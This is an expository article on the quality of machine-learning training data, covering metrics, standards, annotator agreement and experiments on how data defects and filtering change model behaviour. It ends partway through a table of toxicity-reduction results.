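# Training data quality: its effect on machine behaviour and the measurement of its ethical dimensions

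## What training data is and what its quality means

Training data is the set of examples from which a machine learning system sets its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what output it gives for a given input. In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules, whereas in machine learning the programmer writes a procedure for adjusting parameters and most of the rules come from the examples. To train a program that sorts loan applications, a bank can use past applications and records of who repaid. A company building a chatbot trains it on a large part of the public web. In both cases, the data comes from people who never meet the developers, and the results affect other people.

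Training data quality is both technical and ethical. Technical quality concerns whether the data is correct, complete, consistent and useful for the model's performance. Ethical quality concerns what developers owe to the people the data describes, comes from or affects. This includes whether those people agreed to the use and whether the data leaves out some group. Both matter because a model learns its behaviour from examples.

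### How a model gets behaviour from examples

An example usually has two parts. The input is what the model receives, such as a chest X-ray, and the label is the answer that goes with it, such as "pneumonia". A person who attaches labels is called an annotator. The choice of annotator matters. Hagendorff (2021) points out in *Linking Human And Machine Behavior* that developers of medical imaging systems use experts rather than crowd workers because the model has to learn expert judgement from the labels.

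Most of a language model's training needs no annotators because the labels come from the text itself. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe this process for a small language model whose training data they published in full. They joined documents into one long stream and cut it into windows of 4,097 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token after the first from those before it in the window, and the label is the token that actually comes next. Each window therefore yields 4,096 training examples.

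Training adjusts the parameters so as to reduce the average loss over all the examples:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The model $f$, with its current parameters $\theta$, produces an output for each of the $n$ inputs $x_i$. The loss function $\ell$ compares each output with the label $y_i$ and returns a number that is larger the worse the error. $L$ is the average of these numbers. The usual training method, gradient descent, calculates which direction of change in each parameter would lower $L$, moves all the parameters a small step in those directions, and repeats.

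Every example has the same weight in this sum, $1/n$, so a kind of case counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, make the effect visible by splitting the sum into a majority group of $n_1$ examples and a minority group of $n_0$. If $\bar L_1$ and $\bar L_0$ stand for each group's own average loss, then

$$L = \frac{n_1}{n}\,\bar L_1 + \frac{n_0}{n}\,\bar L_0 .$$

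Suppose that 970 of 1,000 examples belong to the majority, with an average loss of 0.1, and 30 to the minority, with an average loss of 1.0. The overall average is 0.127, which looks low even though the minority's loss is ten times the majority's. Training to minimize the overall average gives little incentive to correct this, because cutting the loss on each majority example by 0.01 lowers the average as much as cutting the loss on each minority example by about 0.32. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) introduced the term "representation disparity" for a low average loss that hides a high loss for a small group.

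The weighting also affects the order in which a model learns. Bachoc and colleagues took an image task in which the minority made up about 3 percent of the examples, trained a network on the majority alone, and then continued training on all the data. The parameters had to change by only about 0.6 percent of their overall size, but this took an average of 469 passes through the data over thirty runs. The researchers describe a standard training run as a few hundred passes, so a developer who stops at the usual point may well have a model that has learned little except the majority. Their proofs assume that the minority contributes very little to the total loss, so the delay will differ from case to case, and with longer training the model does eventually learn the minority.

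Something similar holds for the facts that language models can recall. Earlier experiments, reviewed in *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), found that models answer a question more accurately when more training documents mention the person or thing it concerns, and that common facts can suppress the recall of related rare ones. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a model of about a billion parameters after every 20,000 training steps. The model recalled frequent facts better, but frequency alone did not explain which facts it learned and which it later forgot. The point in training at which a fact first appeared may also matter. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that facts occurring exactly once in the data are associated with a greater capacity for discovery, meaning output that goes beyond what the data contained. This association does not contradict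 the finding that models recall rare facts poorly.

A case that never occurs in the training data adds no term to the training loss, so training neither rewards nor penalises the model's output for it. That output is a guess extrapolated from the most similar cases in the data. A model trained only on X-rays of adults will still return a diagnosis for a child's X-ray, without an error message.

Training gives wrong labels the same weight as right ones. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports experiments in which researchers replaced every label in a collection of images with a random one and left the training settings unchanged. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, as they did when only some of the labels were wrong. On new images, with ten classes to choose from, the error rate approached 90 percent as the labels became fully random, which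 is the rate expected from guessing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that such networks may still be able to generalise, but their capacity to fit data does not explain why they generalise when they do. For data quality, the result means that a perfect score on the training examples is no evidence that the labels are correct.

### Test data, stages of training and the pipeline

Developers therefore keep some data out of training. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online text of the definitions in the EU's AI Act, distinguishes kinds of data by their use. Developers use training data to fit the parameters and validation data to tune the settings that training does not fit, such as the size of each step. They use testing data for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market, and input data is what the system receives once it is in use. The evaluation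 easily loses its independence if test examples leak into training, which inflates the score without improving the model in practice. For this reason *Data Quality Awareness*, a 2026 survey by Dong, Sahri and Palpanas, treats the separation of training and test sets as a part of data quality in its own right. A test set from the same source as the training set will also usually have the same gaps. If 3 percent of the test cases come from the minority, the average score again hides how well the model performs on that minority.

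Large language models are trained in stages. The first, pretraining, is broad training on a very large corpus. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen set. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining and 100 billion for an intermediate stage aimed at mathematics, code and question answering. Later stages used worked examples of good responses, then pairs of better and worse responses, and finally reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that meet some criterion.

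Before training, the data goes through a pipeline of steps that collect, filter, clean, label and combine it. Ettinger and colleagues document theirs in unusual detail. For the web portion, they began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted the text from the page code. They then filtered out spam and adult sites, documents that were too short or too long, text full of symbols or repetition, and anything that a language classifier did not identify as English. This left 38.8 billion documents, about 15 percent of the original number. Removing exact copies, near copies and repeated boilerplate reduced the number to 9.7 billion.

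One classifier then sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics, and another gave each document a quality score. The team had trained the second classifier with question-and-answer and chatbot text as positive examples and general web text as negative ones, so a high quality score means that a document resembles question-and-answer or chatbot text. The team also filtered a separate collection of academic PDFs for personal information, based on whether each type of document is meant for the public. Under this rule, a conference paper that gives an author's name and employer would be kept, but a bank statement with the same details would be removed. The filter removed 4.9 percent of the PDFs that had passed the earlier steps.

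The last step was mixing. The team trained many small models on different proportions of the sources, measured how each did on a set of tasks, and fitted a statistical model to predict the best proportions. They also repeated the highest-scoring web documents. In one of their illustrations, the top 5 percent appear seven times and the bottom 40 percent not at all. A document that appears seven times has seven times the weight in the average loss, and a web page in Swahili, which the language filter removed near the start, has none. A pipeline for a system that sorts X-rays or loan applications would look different, with far fewer records and a labelling step that uses annotators or past decisions, but each step would still change which examples go into the average and how often.

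### What counts as machine behaviour

In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) proposed that scientists study machines somewhat as biologists study animals, by observing what they do in particular environments. Machine behaviour is then the observable output of a system in given circumstances. This definition assumes nothing about what happens inside the system, which is useful because outsiders can often see only the inputs and outputs of a commercial product. Rahwan and colleagues ask, for example, whether an algorithm that scores the likelihood of reoffending for parole decisions behaves unexpectedly on data very unlike its training data. A good record on familiar cases would not answer this question, because behaviour is defined by the circumstances as well as the output.

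Training data is one of several causes of behaviour. Rahwan and colleagues also list developers' updates after release, the system's experience in use, and engineers' design choices, such as a network's architecture or the size of its training steps. Later training alone can change behaviour a great deal. Ettinger and colleagues made two models from the same pretrained base. Olmo 3 Think writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, while Olmo 3 Instruct answers briefly and directly. Both models were pretrained on the same web pages, so those pages cannot explain the difference.

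The link between human behaviour and a model's behaviour is even looser. Hagendorff, who is mainly concerned with data that records human conduct, describes the influence as indirect and warns against treating the two as equivalent. When a fault in a model resembles one in its data, there is reason to suspect the data, but the resemblance doesn't prove that the data caused the fault. Experiments that change only the data provide much better evidence.

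### Quality as fitness for use

The standard definition of data quality is fitness for use, or how well data serves a stated purpose. By this definition, we can judge a dataset's quality only in relation to a particular purpose.

Researchers make data quality easier to work with by dividing it into dimensions, which are individual aspects such as completeness. A metric gives a dimension a value. Dong and colleagues define a metric as a function that takes all or part of a dataset and returns a number, a category, or a yes or no. *How to Define the Quality of Data?* (Matoni, Kesper and Taentzer, 2025) similarly treats dimensions as qualitative descriptions of what to evaluate, and metrics as the measurable expressions that follow. The order matters because researchers can name a dimension without having a metric for it, or compute a metric that captures only a small part of the dimension.

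ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a technical report from a European standards organisation, gives the example of a log of five readings from an industrial pump. Each reading should contain a time, the pump's identifier, a temperature, a vibration level and a pressure. The log is meant for predicting when the pump will fail, which requires all five values. Three of the 25 values are missing, so the completeness metric, the share of required values that are present, is 22/25, or 88 percent.

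Suppose a maintenance office wants the same log only to check whether readings arrive every five minutes. For this it needs just the time and the identifier. All ten of those values are present, so completeness is now 100 percent, although nobody has changed the log. The log would still be a poor basis for predicting failures in other pumps, because every reading comes from one machine, and the completeness metric does not measure this.

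The same thing happens with very large datasets. When Ettinger and colleagues judged their small models on different sets of tasks, favouring question answering, mathematics or code, the best mix of documents from the same pool changed too. In medicine, Dong and colleagues point out that a generic dataset that developers use for a specialised diagnosis may be accurate and complete as a record and still lead to a model that puts patients at risk.

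There is agreement on the general phrase but not on its parts. Matoni and colleagues screened more than 8,700 records and found 35 publications with an original definition of data quality in terms of dimensions. These works disagree about which dimensions to include and how to define them, despite an international standard and a few widely cited frameworks. The phrase also does not specify whose use is meant, and in practice it is normally the developer's. A set of loan records can suit a lender very well even if the applicants never learned that their records would train a model, and counting missing values would not reveal that. ETSI's general principles include the need to consider metrics of bias, privacy and fairness, whereas Hagendorff complained in 2021 that existing measures of data quality were solely technical.

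Development teams routinely score the technical quality of training data but seldom its ethical quality. The reason may lie in the nature of what they would be measuring, or merely in the habits of the people who build datasets.

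## How technical data quality is defined and calculated

### From a survey of data users to international standards

Much of the vocabulary of technical data quality comes from a survey in the 1990s. Wang and Strong (1996), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argued that firms trying to improve their data focused too narrowly on accuracy, while the people who used the data had a much broader idea of quality. They studied that idea with methods from market research. They first asked 25 people in industry and 112 business students with work experience which attributes they associated with data quality, and collected 179 attributes. They then mailed 1,500 business school graduates a questionnaire about the importance of 118 attributes, and 355 returned usable ratings. Factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items with similar patterns of ratings, reduced these attributes to 20 dimensions. Another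 30 people sorted the dimensions into categories, and Wang and Strong kept 15 of the dimensions.

The 15 dimensions form four groups. Intrinsic quality belongs to the data itself and covers accuracy, objectivity, believability and reputation. Contextual quality depends on the task and covers whether the data is relevant, timely, complete, sufficient in amount and valuable to the user. Representational quality covers whether people can interpret the data easily and whether its format is concise and consistent. Accessibility covers how easily users can get the data and how well it is protected from unauthorised access.

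Wang and Strong surveyed people who used data to make business decisions, but not the people whom the records described, and the results reflect this. The access security dimension, for example, included an item about keeping data away from competitors. Wang and Strong dropped traceability, the dimension closest to provenance, because participants did not consistently place it in any one category and had not rated it among the most important. The original 179 attributes include "confidentiality" and "unbiased", but not consent.

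In 2008, the international standards organisations ISO and IEC published 25012, a general data quality model for structured data in computer systems (ISO/IEC, 2008). It has fifteen characteristics, the standards' word for dimensions, each of which is inherent, system-dependent or both. Inherent quality lies in the data, such as whether the values agree with each other, while system-dependent quality comes from the hardware and software, such as a backup program that makes lost data recoverable. *ISO 25012*, an online guide to the standard, defines quality as the degree to which data satisfies the requirements of the organisation that owns the data product. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 25024, added formulas.

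In November 2024 the same organisations extended the model to machine learning with standard 5259-2, *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024). The new standard drops confidentiality, keeps 14 other characteristics from the 2008 model and adds nine for analytics and machine learning, for a total of 23. It still defines quality as fitness for use, but the user is now explicitly an organisation. Data has quality when it fulfils "the organization's data requirements for a specific context", as quoted in *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026). The *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute similarly advises organisations to match the level of quality to the purpose, because higher quality usually costs more.

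The technical report ETSI published in May 2026 is meant as groundwork for a future standard. It gives formulas for 18 metrics: completeness, reliability, redundancy, accuracy, timeliness, consistency, integrity, uniqueness, precision, availability, coverage, lineage, anonymity, label quality, traceability, confidentiality, measurement bias and representation bias. The metrics overlap considerably. Redundancy and uniqueness scores add up to 100 percent if they use the same definition of a duplicate. Lineage and traceability both measure the share of important data elements that have a documented history, and integrity is the average of completeness, accuracy and consistency.

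### Formulas for six common metrics

Most of the metrics in the ISO standards have the same form, as Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, point out:

$$X = \frac{A}{B}$$

Here $B$ is the number of elements to which a requirement applies and $A$ is the number that meet it. The examples below come from ETSI, which also uses this form.

| Metric | $A$ | $B$ | Example | Needed besides the data |
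|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | required values that are present | all required values | 22 of 25 values in a pump log: 88% | a list of what is required |
| Accuracy | values equal to the true value | values checked | 6 of 10 product weights: 60% | the true values |
| Consistency | records that obey a rule | records checked | 3 of 4 discount prices below the normal price: 75% | the rule |
| Uniqueness | distinct records | all records | 3 of 5 customer records: 60% | a choice of identifying field |
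| Timeliness | records that arrive within a time limit | all records | 3 of 5 card payments: 60% | a time limit and a log of event and arrival times |
| Label quality | labels that match an expert's | labels checked | 7 of 10 labelled road objects: 70% | the expert's labels |

The choice of element can change a score as much as the data does. The pump log scores 88 percent if we count values. Its three missing values are in three different rows, so if we count complete rows instead, as the ISO metric for record completeness does, two of the five rows pass and the score is 40 percent. The lower score is the relevant one for a developer whose training method discards incomplete rows.

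Accuracy as a share of correct values takes no account of how wrong the other values are. For numerical data, the mean absolute error does this:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |x_i - t_i|$$

where $x_i$ is the recorded value and $t_i$ the true one. Four of the ten product weights are wrong, by 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 kg, so the mean absolute error is 1.4/10, or 0.14 kg. A related measure, the root mean squared error, squares each error before averaging and takes the square root at the end. It comes to about 0.24 kg, because squaring gives the two larger errors more weight.

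A consistency score depends on which rules are checked. In ETSI's table of four products, a computer mouse has a discount price (€30) higher than its normal price (€25), and a monitor has its category in capital letters, unlike the rest. One product in four breaks the pricing rule and one breaks the format rule, so each rule gives 75 percent. A third rule, on calculations, gives 100 percent, and the average of the three is 83.3 percent. Adding more rules that every product already meets would raise the average without correcting any errors in the table.

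A uniqueness score depends on what makes two records count as the same. The five customer records contain three different national identity numbers, which gives the score of 60 percent. But two of the records that share a number have different names and email addresses, so they may well belong to two people, one of whose numbers was mistyped. Counting by email address gives four distinct customers and a score of 80 percent. Deleting records that repeat an identity number could therefore remove a real person from the data.

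In the timeliness example, a bank wants card payments to reach its fraud monitoring system within 120 seconds. The five payments took 50, 95, 135, 33 and 160 seconds. The average of 94.6 seconds is within the limit, but two payments arrived too late. The share of payments that arrive on time is therefore more useful for fraud detection than the average.

ETSI's report defines label quality as the share of labels that match a gold standard, a set of labels validated by experts. In its example dataset for self-driving cars, each label consists of a class, such as "truck", and a box drawn around the object. Two labels have the wrong class, and a third has the right class but a badly placed box. A box's score is the area that the annotator's box and the expert's box share, divided by the total area they cover together. The third label's box scores 0.88, below the required 0.9.

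### What the data cannot supply

Judging by the last column of the table, hardly any of these scores can be computed from the data alone. Jung and colleagues sorted the ISO metrics by what a program would need to compute them. Some need only the data, such as the number of missing values. Others also need a parameter, such as a permitted range, which an expert can set or a program can learn from a clean reference dataset. A program cannot compute the rest, such as whether users find the data accessible or whether it is representative, because they require human judgement. Jung and colleagues then wrote software for 20 metrics in the dimensions closest to the data itself (accuracy, completeness, consistency, currentness and timeliness), and only seven needed no parameter.

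Even counting missing values takes some knowledge of the data, such as whether a question mark or the number −999 stands for "missing". ETSI adds that some gaps are legitimate. A person who has never married has no date of marriage, so a metric that counts that blank as a defect would be wrong.

The standards mostly leave the user to supply this outside knowledge. ISO/IEC 25024, for example, defines syntactic accuracy as the number of syntactically accurate values divided by the number of values that should be syntactically accurate, but doesn't explain how to recognise an accurate value. Jung and colleagues say this is why organisations hardly use the ISO metrics. Their own software learns what is normal from reference data, so the problem becomes finding data that is already clean.

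They tested it on a table of 1,000 hospital records by corrupting up to half of the values in a column and recomputing the scores. Their metric for syntactic accuracy checks whether a value occurs in the reference data. At the highest error rate, typing errors lowered it by 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, but replacing values with others from the same column lowered it by only 0.004, because the swapped values were all legitimate, though wrong for their records. A range check missed numbers that the researchers had divided by 100, as might happen with a mistake in units. One consistency metric, which counts values that occur only once in a column, improved as the data got worse, because every typing error created a new unique value. The metric that detected the swaps best fell by 0.89. It checks whether values in different columns belong together, as a postcode and a city do, using pairings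 the software had learned from the reference data. Another metric, which fell by 0.57, used a language model to judge whether each value was plausible given the rest of the record. Both depend on an outside source of truth, and any errors in that source affect the score.

Accuracy is the hardest dimension to calculate because it compares the data with the world. *A Survey on Data Quality Dimensions and Tools for Machine Learning* (2024) quotes Wand and Wang's older definition of data quality as the quality of the mapping between a real-world state and the state of an information system. A dataset normally contains only the information system's side of this mapping. After scoring a US census dataset, ETSI says that true accuracy is often impossible to calculate for demographic data, since it would require checking, for example, each person's stated income against tax records.

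When the true values are unavailable, people measure accuracy against a substitute. ETSI also scored simulated sensor readings from a jet engine, and counted a temperature as accurate if it lay within three standard deviations of the mean of the same readings. All 192 passed, for an accuracy of 100 percent. But the score measures how typical each reading is of the set, so readings from a sensor that was always ten degrees too high would pass too, because their mean would also be ten degrees too high. The report gives the expected range as 640 to 645 degrees Celsius in one place and degrees Rankine in another. These are very different temperatures (642 degrees Rankine is about 84 degrees Celsius), but the score is the same for both.

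### Labels and disagreement between annotators

A gold standard is expensive and sometimes does not exist, so developers often have several annotators label the same examples and measure how far they agree. The share of identical answers is easy to compute but flatters the annotators, who would sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this with two annotators:

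$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share that chance alone would produce, given how often each annotator uses each label. Suppose two people label 100 online comments as abusive or acceptable. They agree that 5 are abusive and 85 are acceptable, and each of them marks 5 more as abusive that the other accepts. Observed agreement is 0.90. Each annotator calls 10 percent of the comments abusive, so by chance they would agree on $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$ of them. Kappa is then $0.08/0.18$, or about 0.44. The annotators look almost unanimous, but of the 15 comments that at least one of them found abusive, they agreed on only five.

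High agreement between annotators does not prove that their labels are accurate, because annotators with the same training or the same faulty instructions can all make the same mistake. Low agreement may come from careless annotators, unclear instructions, an ambiguous example or real differences of opinion. Further tests could establish whether a bone in an X-ray is broken, but whether a joke is offensive depends on whom one asks, so a gold standard for that question records the opinion of whoever set it.

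Developers usually handle disagreement between annotators in the same way, whatever its cause. They collect, say, five labels for each comment, keep the most common one and discard the rest. A comment that all five annotators call abusive then gets the same label as one that only three call abusive. In the second case, only four of the ten possible pairs of annotators agree, but the finished dataset has no record of this. If the same two people are in the minority every time, perhaps because they understand a dialect that the others do not, their judgement has no influence on the model. A completeness check would still give the dataset 100 percent, because every comment has a label. If the majority label also serves as the gold standard, the label quality metric counts the two dissenters' answers as errors.

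Keeping the individual labels avoids this. The developer can then train the model on the proportions, with a target of 0.6 instead of 1 for the divided comment, or look at who disagreed and why. Proportions are a poor choice when a right answer exists and some annotators got it wrong, because the model then learns their mistakes as if they were a legitimate minority view. The developer therefore has to decide whether a disagreement is an error before applying any formula.

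### How developers judge web-scale text

The formulas above suit tables. Web text has no required fields, and nobody could check billions of pages against the truth or have experts label them. Developers of language models therefore remove duplicates and apply rules of thumb and trained classifiers instead.

Exact copies are easy to find, because a program can reduce each document to a short code (a hash) and compare the codes. For near copies, developers usually break each document into overlapping sequences of words and compute how many the two documents share:

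$$J(D_1, D_2) = \frac{|D_1 \cap D_2|}{|D_1 \cup D_2|}$$

"The cat sat on the mat" and "the cat sat on the rug" each contain four three-word sequences. Three of the five distinct sequences appear in both sentences, so their similarity $J$ is 0.6. Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take far too long. MinHash estimates $J$ from a small number of hashes per document, but it misses some near copies. With the settings used for FineWeb, a large web corpus from 2024, it detects about 77 percent of pairs with a similarity of 0.75.

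Developers do not value uniqueness for its own sake, and removing more duplicates does not always improve a model. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, first removed duplicates across all their snapshots of the web at once, but this did not improve the models they trained. In one old snapshot, the small part they kept was worse training data than the part they removed. They then switched to removing duplicates within each snapshot separately. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates thoroughly and then repeated the highest-scoring documents.

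The rules of thumb count surface features. FineWeb drops a document if 12 percent or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, if 10 percent or more of its characters are in repeated lines, or if 67 percent or more of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Such rules remove a lot of menus, lists of links and broken pages, but they would also remove many poems. The team found the thresholds by comparing statistics of better and worse web data, then trained small models with and without each rule and kept the rules that improved the models' test results. For *FineWeb2* (2025), which covers more than 1,000 languages, the team adapted the filters to each language and again chose between designs by training models, in nine of the languages.

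A classifier learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Developers train a small model to distinguish text they want more of from ordinary web text. The model scores every document in the collection, usually between 0 and 1, for how much it resembles the preferred text, and the developers keep the documents above a threshold. The result depends on which examples they prefer. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), Li, Fang and colleagues used instructions with model answers, together with posts from an online forum where people ask for simple explanations, and kept the top 10 percent of documents. The classifier for Olmo 3 learned from similar material. FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, was selected based on a language model's ratings of how educational pages were.

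Developers choose between such filters mainly by results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *DataComp-LM* made this into a competition. Participants receive the same pool of web text and the same training procedure, change only the selection of data, and compare the resulting models on up to 53 tasks. The quality of a dataset $D$ is in effect

$$Q(D) = S(T(D))$$

where $T$ is the fixed training procedure and $S$ the average benchmark score of the model that it produces. Nobody needs to read the documents, and when Li and colleagues did compare their filters with human judgements of document quality, they found the judgements of limited use for selecting training data. The same idea appears in a scheme for language data reviewed in *A Survey on Data Quality Dimensions and Tools for Machine Learning*, where classifier performance is itself one of the dimensions of quality.

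This definition is reasonable because it gives fitness for use an explicit purpose and a repeatable test, and a committee's opinion of web pages is unlikely to be a better guide. But "quality" then means "raises the score", so the result depends on which scores the developers look at. With FineWeb-Edu, a stricter threshold improved results on tests of knowledge and reasoning but made them markedly worse on two tests of everyday common sense. Neither the stricter nor the looser threshold selected better text in general, and the team chose one in between. A property that no benchmark tests, such as whether a page's author agreed to its use, can affect $Q$ only by accident. The tests are also usually run on small models to save money, so the filter that scores best may not be the best one for a large model.

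### What the recent standards list beyond technical matters

The two recent documents go beyond correctness and usefulness. The nine additions in ISO/IEC 5259-2 include representativeness, balance, diversity and identifiability, and ETSI's list includes anonymity, confidentiality and representation bias. The final draft of the ISO standard defines a "data quality subject" as any entity affected by data quality, a definition that seems to include a loan applicant.

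However, the metrics are narrower than their names suggest. According to the overview by Jung and colleagues, the ISO metrics for balance cover properties such as the brightness and resolution of images and the number of images in each category. Two of the metrics for diversity count labels. A collection of portraits could score well on all of these even if it contained only white men. Representativeness and identifiability are more closely related to ethical obligations to people, and both require an expert's judgement.

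Neither list includes consent. The closest entries in ETSI's report are lineage and traceability, which require a record of where the data came from, what was done to it and where it is now. They do not require a record of the terms on which anyone supplied it, so a company that copied a million private photographs and logged every step would score 100 percent on both.

The remaining characteristic is compliance, which both ISO models include. ISO/IEC 25012 defines it as the degree to which data adheres to standards, conventions, regulations in force and similar rules relating to data quality, and ISO/IEC mentions checking data against legislation as one use of the model. Compliance could therefore cover consent where a law requires it and the organisation includes that law among its rules. The characteristic itself does not require consent, so where the law permits a use without it, data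 can be fully compliant even if nobody asked the people it came from. According to Jung and colleagues, a program that has the rules can check the compliance of data items, for example whether a date has the prescribed format, but regulatory compliance due to technology requires expert judgement.

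## How data quality changes what a model does

A dataset with a poor quality score does not necessarily produce a badly behaved model. Researchers have tested the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out" by changing only the data, in small tables, in pretraining text for language models and in fine-tuning sets. The changes affected the models' behaviour in all three settings, but bad data sometimes did very little harm and occasionally helped.

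### Controlled damage to tables

One way to measure the effect of a data defect is to add it to a clean table in controlled amounts. Mohammed, Budach and colleagues (2025) did this for six dimensions of data quality and 19 algorithms in *The effects of data quality on machine learning performance on tabular data*. An earlier version of the study, which Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022) published under nearly the same title, covers 15 algorithms and nine datasets, including German credit records, Iowa house prices and used-car listings.

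The researchers wrote a program for each dimension that damages a table by a chosen amount. To lower completeness, for example, the program replaces randomly chosen values with a placeholder, such as −1 for a person's age. They raised the damage in steps, retrained every algorithm at each step and averaged the results over five runs. The tasks were classification (choosing a category), regression (predicting a number) and clustering (grouping similar records without labels). Budach and colleagues summarised the size of the effects as follows:

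| Damaged dimension | Classification | Regression | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | high | high | high |
| Accuracy of input values | high | high | high |
| Accuracy of labels | high | high | low |
| Balance between classes | moderate | moderate | low |
| Uniqueness | low | moderate | low |
| Consistent representation | low | low | low |

Missing values and wrong values did the most damage. Duplicates and inconsistent spellings of the same category did little harm, although data cleaning often begins with them. Wrong labels hardly affect clustering because clustering algorithms do not use labels.

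Even a "high" effect often appeared only after the data had been heavily damaged. With up to 20 percent of the training labels wrong, most classifiers lost no more than 10 percent of their F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases. This is probably because the errors were random. Suppose that 90 of 100 similar loan applicants repaid. If we flip 20 percent of the labels at random, about 74 applicants will be labelled "repaid", so a model that predicts the more common outcome gives the same answer as before.

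This reasoning also predicts where the tolerance should end. Suppose there are $m$ classes, a share $a$ of the labels is correct, and the errors are spread evenly over the other classes. The correct label is then more common than any one wrong label as long as

$$a > \frac{1-a}{m-1}, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad a > \frac{1}{m}.$$

Budach and colleagues found that once label accuracy fell to $1/m$ or below, where $m$ is the number of classes, classifiers did worse than a baseline that guesses according to how common each class is. With two classes, that threshold is 50 percent.

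Missing values in the test data reduced classifiers' performance more when the training data was complete, because the placeholder for a missing value had not appeared in training. Performance did not fall significantly when less than 40 percent of the training values were missing. So it matters whether the training data resembles the data the model will receive in use, as well as whether it is clean. *The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines* (2025) reports that, across more than 6,000 regression models, cleaning the training and test data in different ways changed the test results and sometimes improved them.

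Errors in the test data can also make a good model look bad. In the experiments by Budach and colleagues, 20 percent more wrong labels in the test set lowered the apparent performance of classifiers by up to about 10 percent, although the models had not changed. A developer might well discard such a model and start again.

No algorithm tolerated every kind of damage. In regression, random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, performed best in most cases and always did better than a single tree. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, did at least as well as ordinary linear regression. But adding noise to the prices of used cars barely affected the linear models, while the trees and forests became much worse. The noise was as likely to raise a price as to lower it, so a straight line fitted through many points stayed roughly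 where it was. In classification, linear models often tolerated inaccurate inputs up to some point and then failed abruptly. A little noise in the inputs lowered the F1 score of a small neural network trained on only 1,000 credit records by more than 10 percent.

These results understate the harm real defects can do, because the damage was artificial and random and affected one dimension at a time. *QuAIL* (2026) points out that errors in real datasets often come from a common cause, such as biased sampling or a faulty source, and that small errors in an important column can have disproportionate effects. In the loan example, suppose all the wrong labels belong to applicants from one district, which accounts for a fifth of the records. Label accuracy is still 80 percent, but the model learns the wrong answer for everyone in that district.

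### Changes to a pretraining corpus

Experiments on language models usually study data quality by adding or removing kinds of text, because there is no perfectly clean version of the web to degrade. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models on different selections from two public corpora, C4 and the Pile. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They then fine-tuned the models on the same tasks, so systematic differences in the results had to come from pretraining.

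"A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data" compares two common filters. The quality filter kept text that resembled Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The toxicity filter used Perspective API, a service that scores text for insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on people's identity. On C4, a mild quality filter that removed 9 percent of the data improved question answering by 2.5 percent on average. A much stricter one that removed 54 percent still improved it by 0.7 percent. The strictest toxicity filter removed 39 percent and made question answering 2.7 percent worse.

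Toxicity filtering made the models less likely to produce toxic text but worse at recognising it, while quality filtering had the opposite effect on both. Quality filtering may have increased toxic output partly because the books in the Pile score highly for quality and contain more profanity and sexual content than the other sources. This cannot be the whole explanation, because removing the *highest*-quality text also increased toxic output.

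Some of the loss from toxicity filtering may come from having less data. However, when Longpre and colleagues removed the 8 percent of C4 with the *lowest* toxicity scores, question answering improved by 1.7 percent. This inverse filtering also gave the best results for recognising toxic text. A company trying to detect abusive posts would therefore need a different corpus from a company making a chatbot for children.

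The quality scores were a poor guide to where filtering would help. Academic and biomedical texts scored among the lowest in the Pile, yet questions in those fields gained the most from quality filtering. Removing a source also had unexpected effects. The model did 2.2 percent better on academic questions without the academic part of the Pile, but 5.9 percent worse without the web pages from Common Crawl. Longpre and colleagues suggest that web pages and books cover so many topics that they make up for the loss of a specialised source.

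Language models usually receive further training before anyone uses them, so the finished product may not share the base model's faults. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic text in pretraining makes toxicity easier to correct afterwards. They trained Olmo-1B, which has about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They varied the share of 4chan posts from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five percentage points and trained two models at each level.

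They then tried several corrections. The simplest was a prompt asking the model to be respectful. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. Steering shifts the model's internal activity, while it writes, away from a direction the researchers have associated with toxicity. The table gives the average toxicity, from 0 to 100, of the models' output for prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about demographic groups.

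| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

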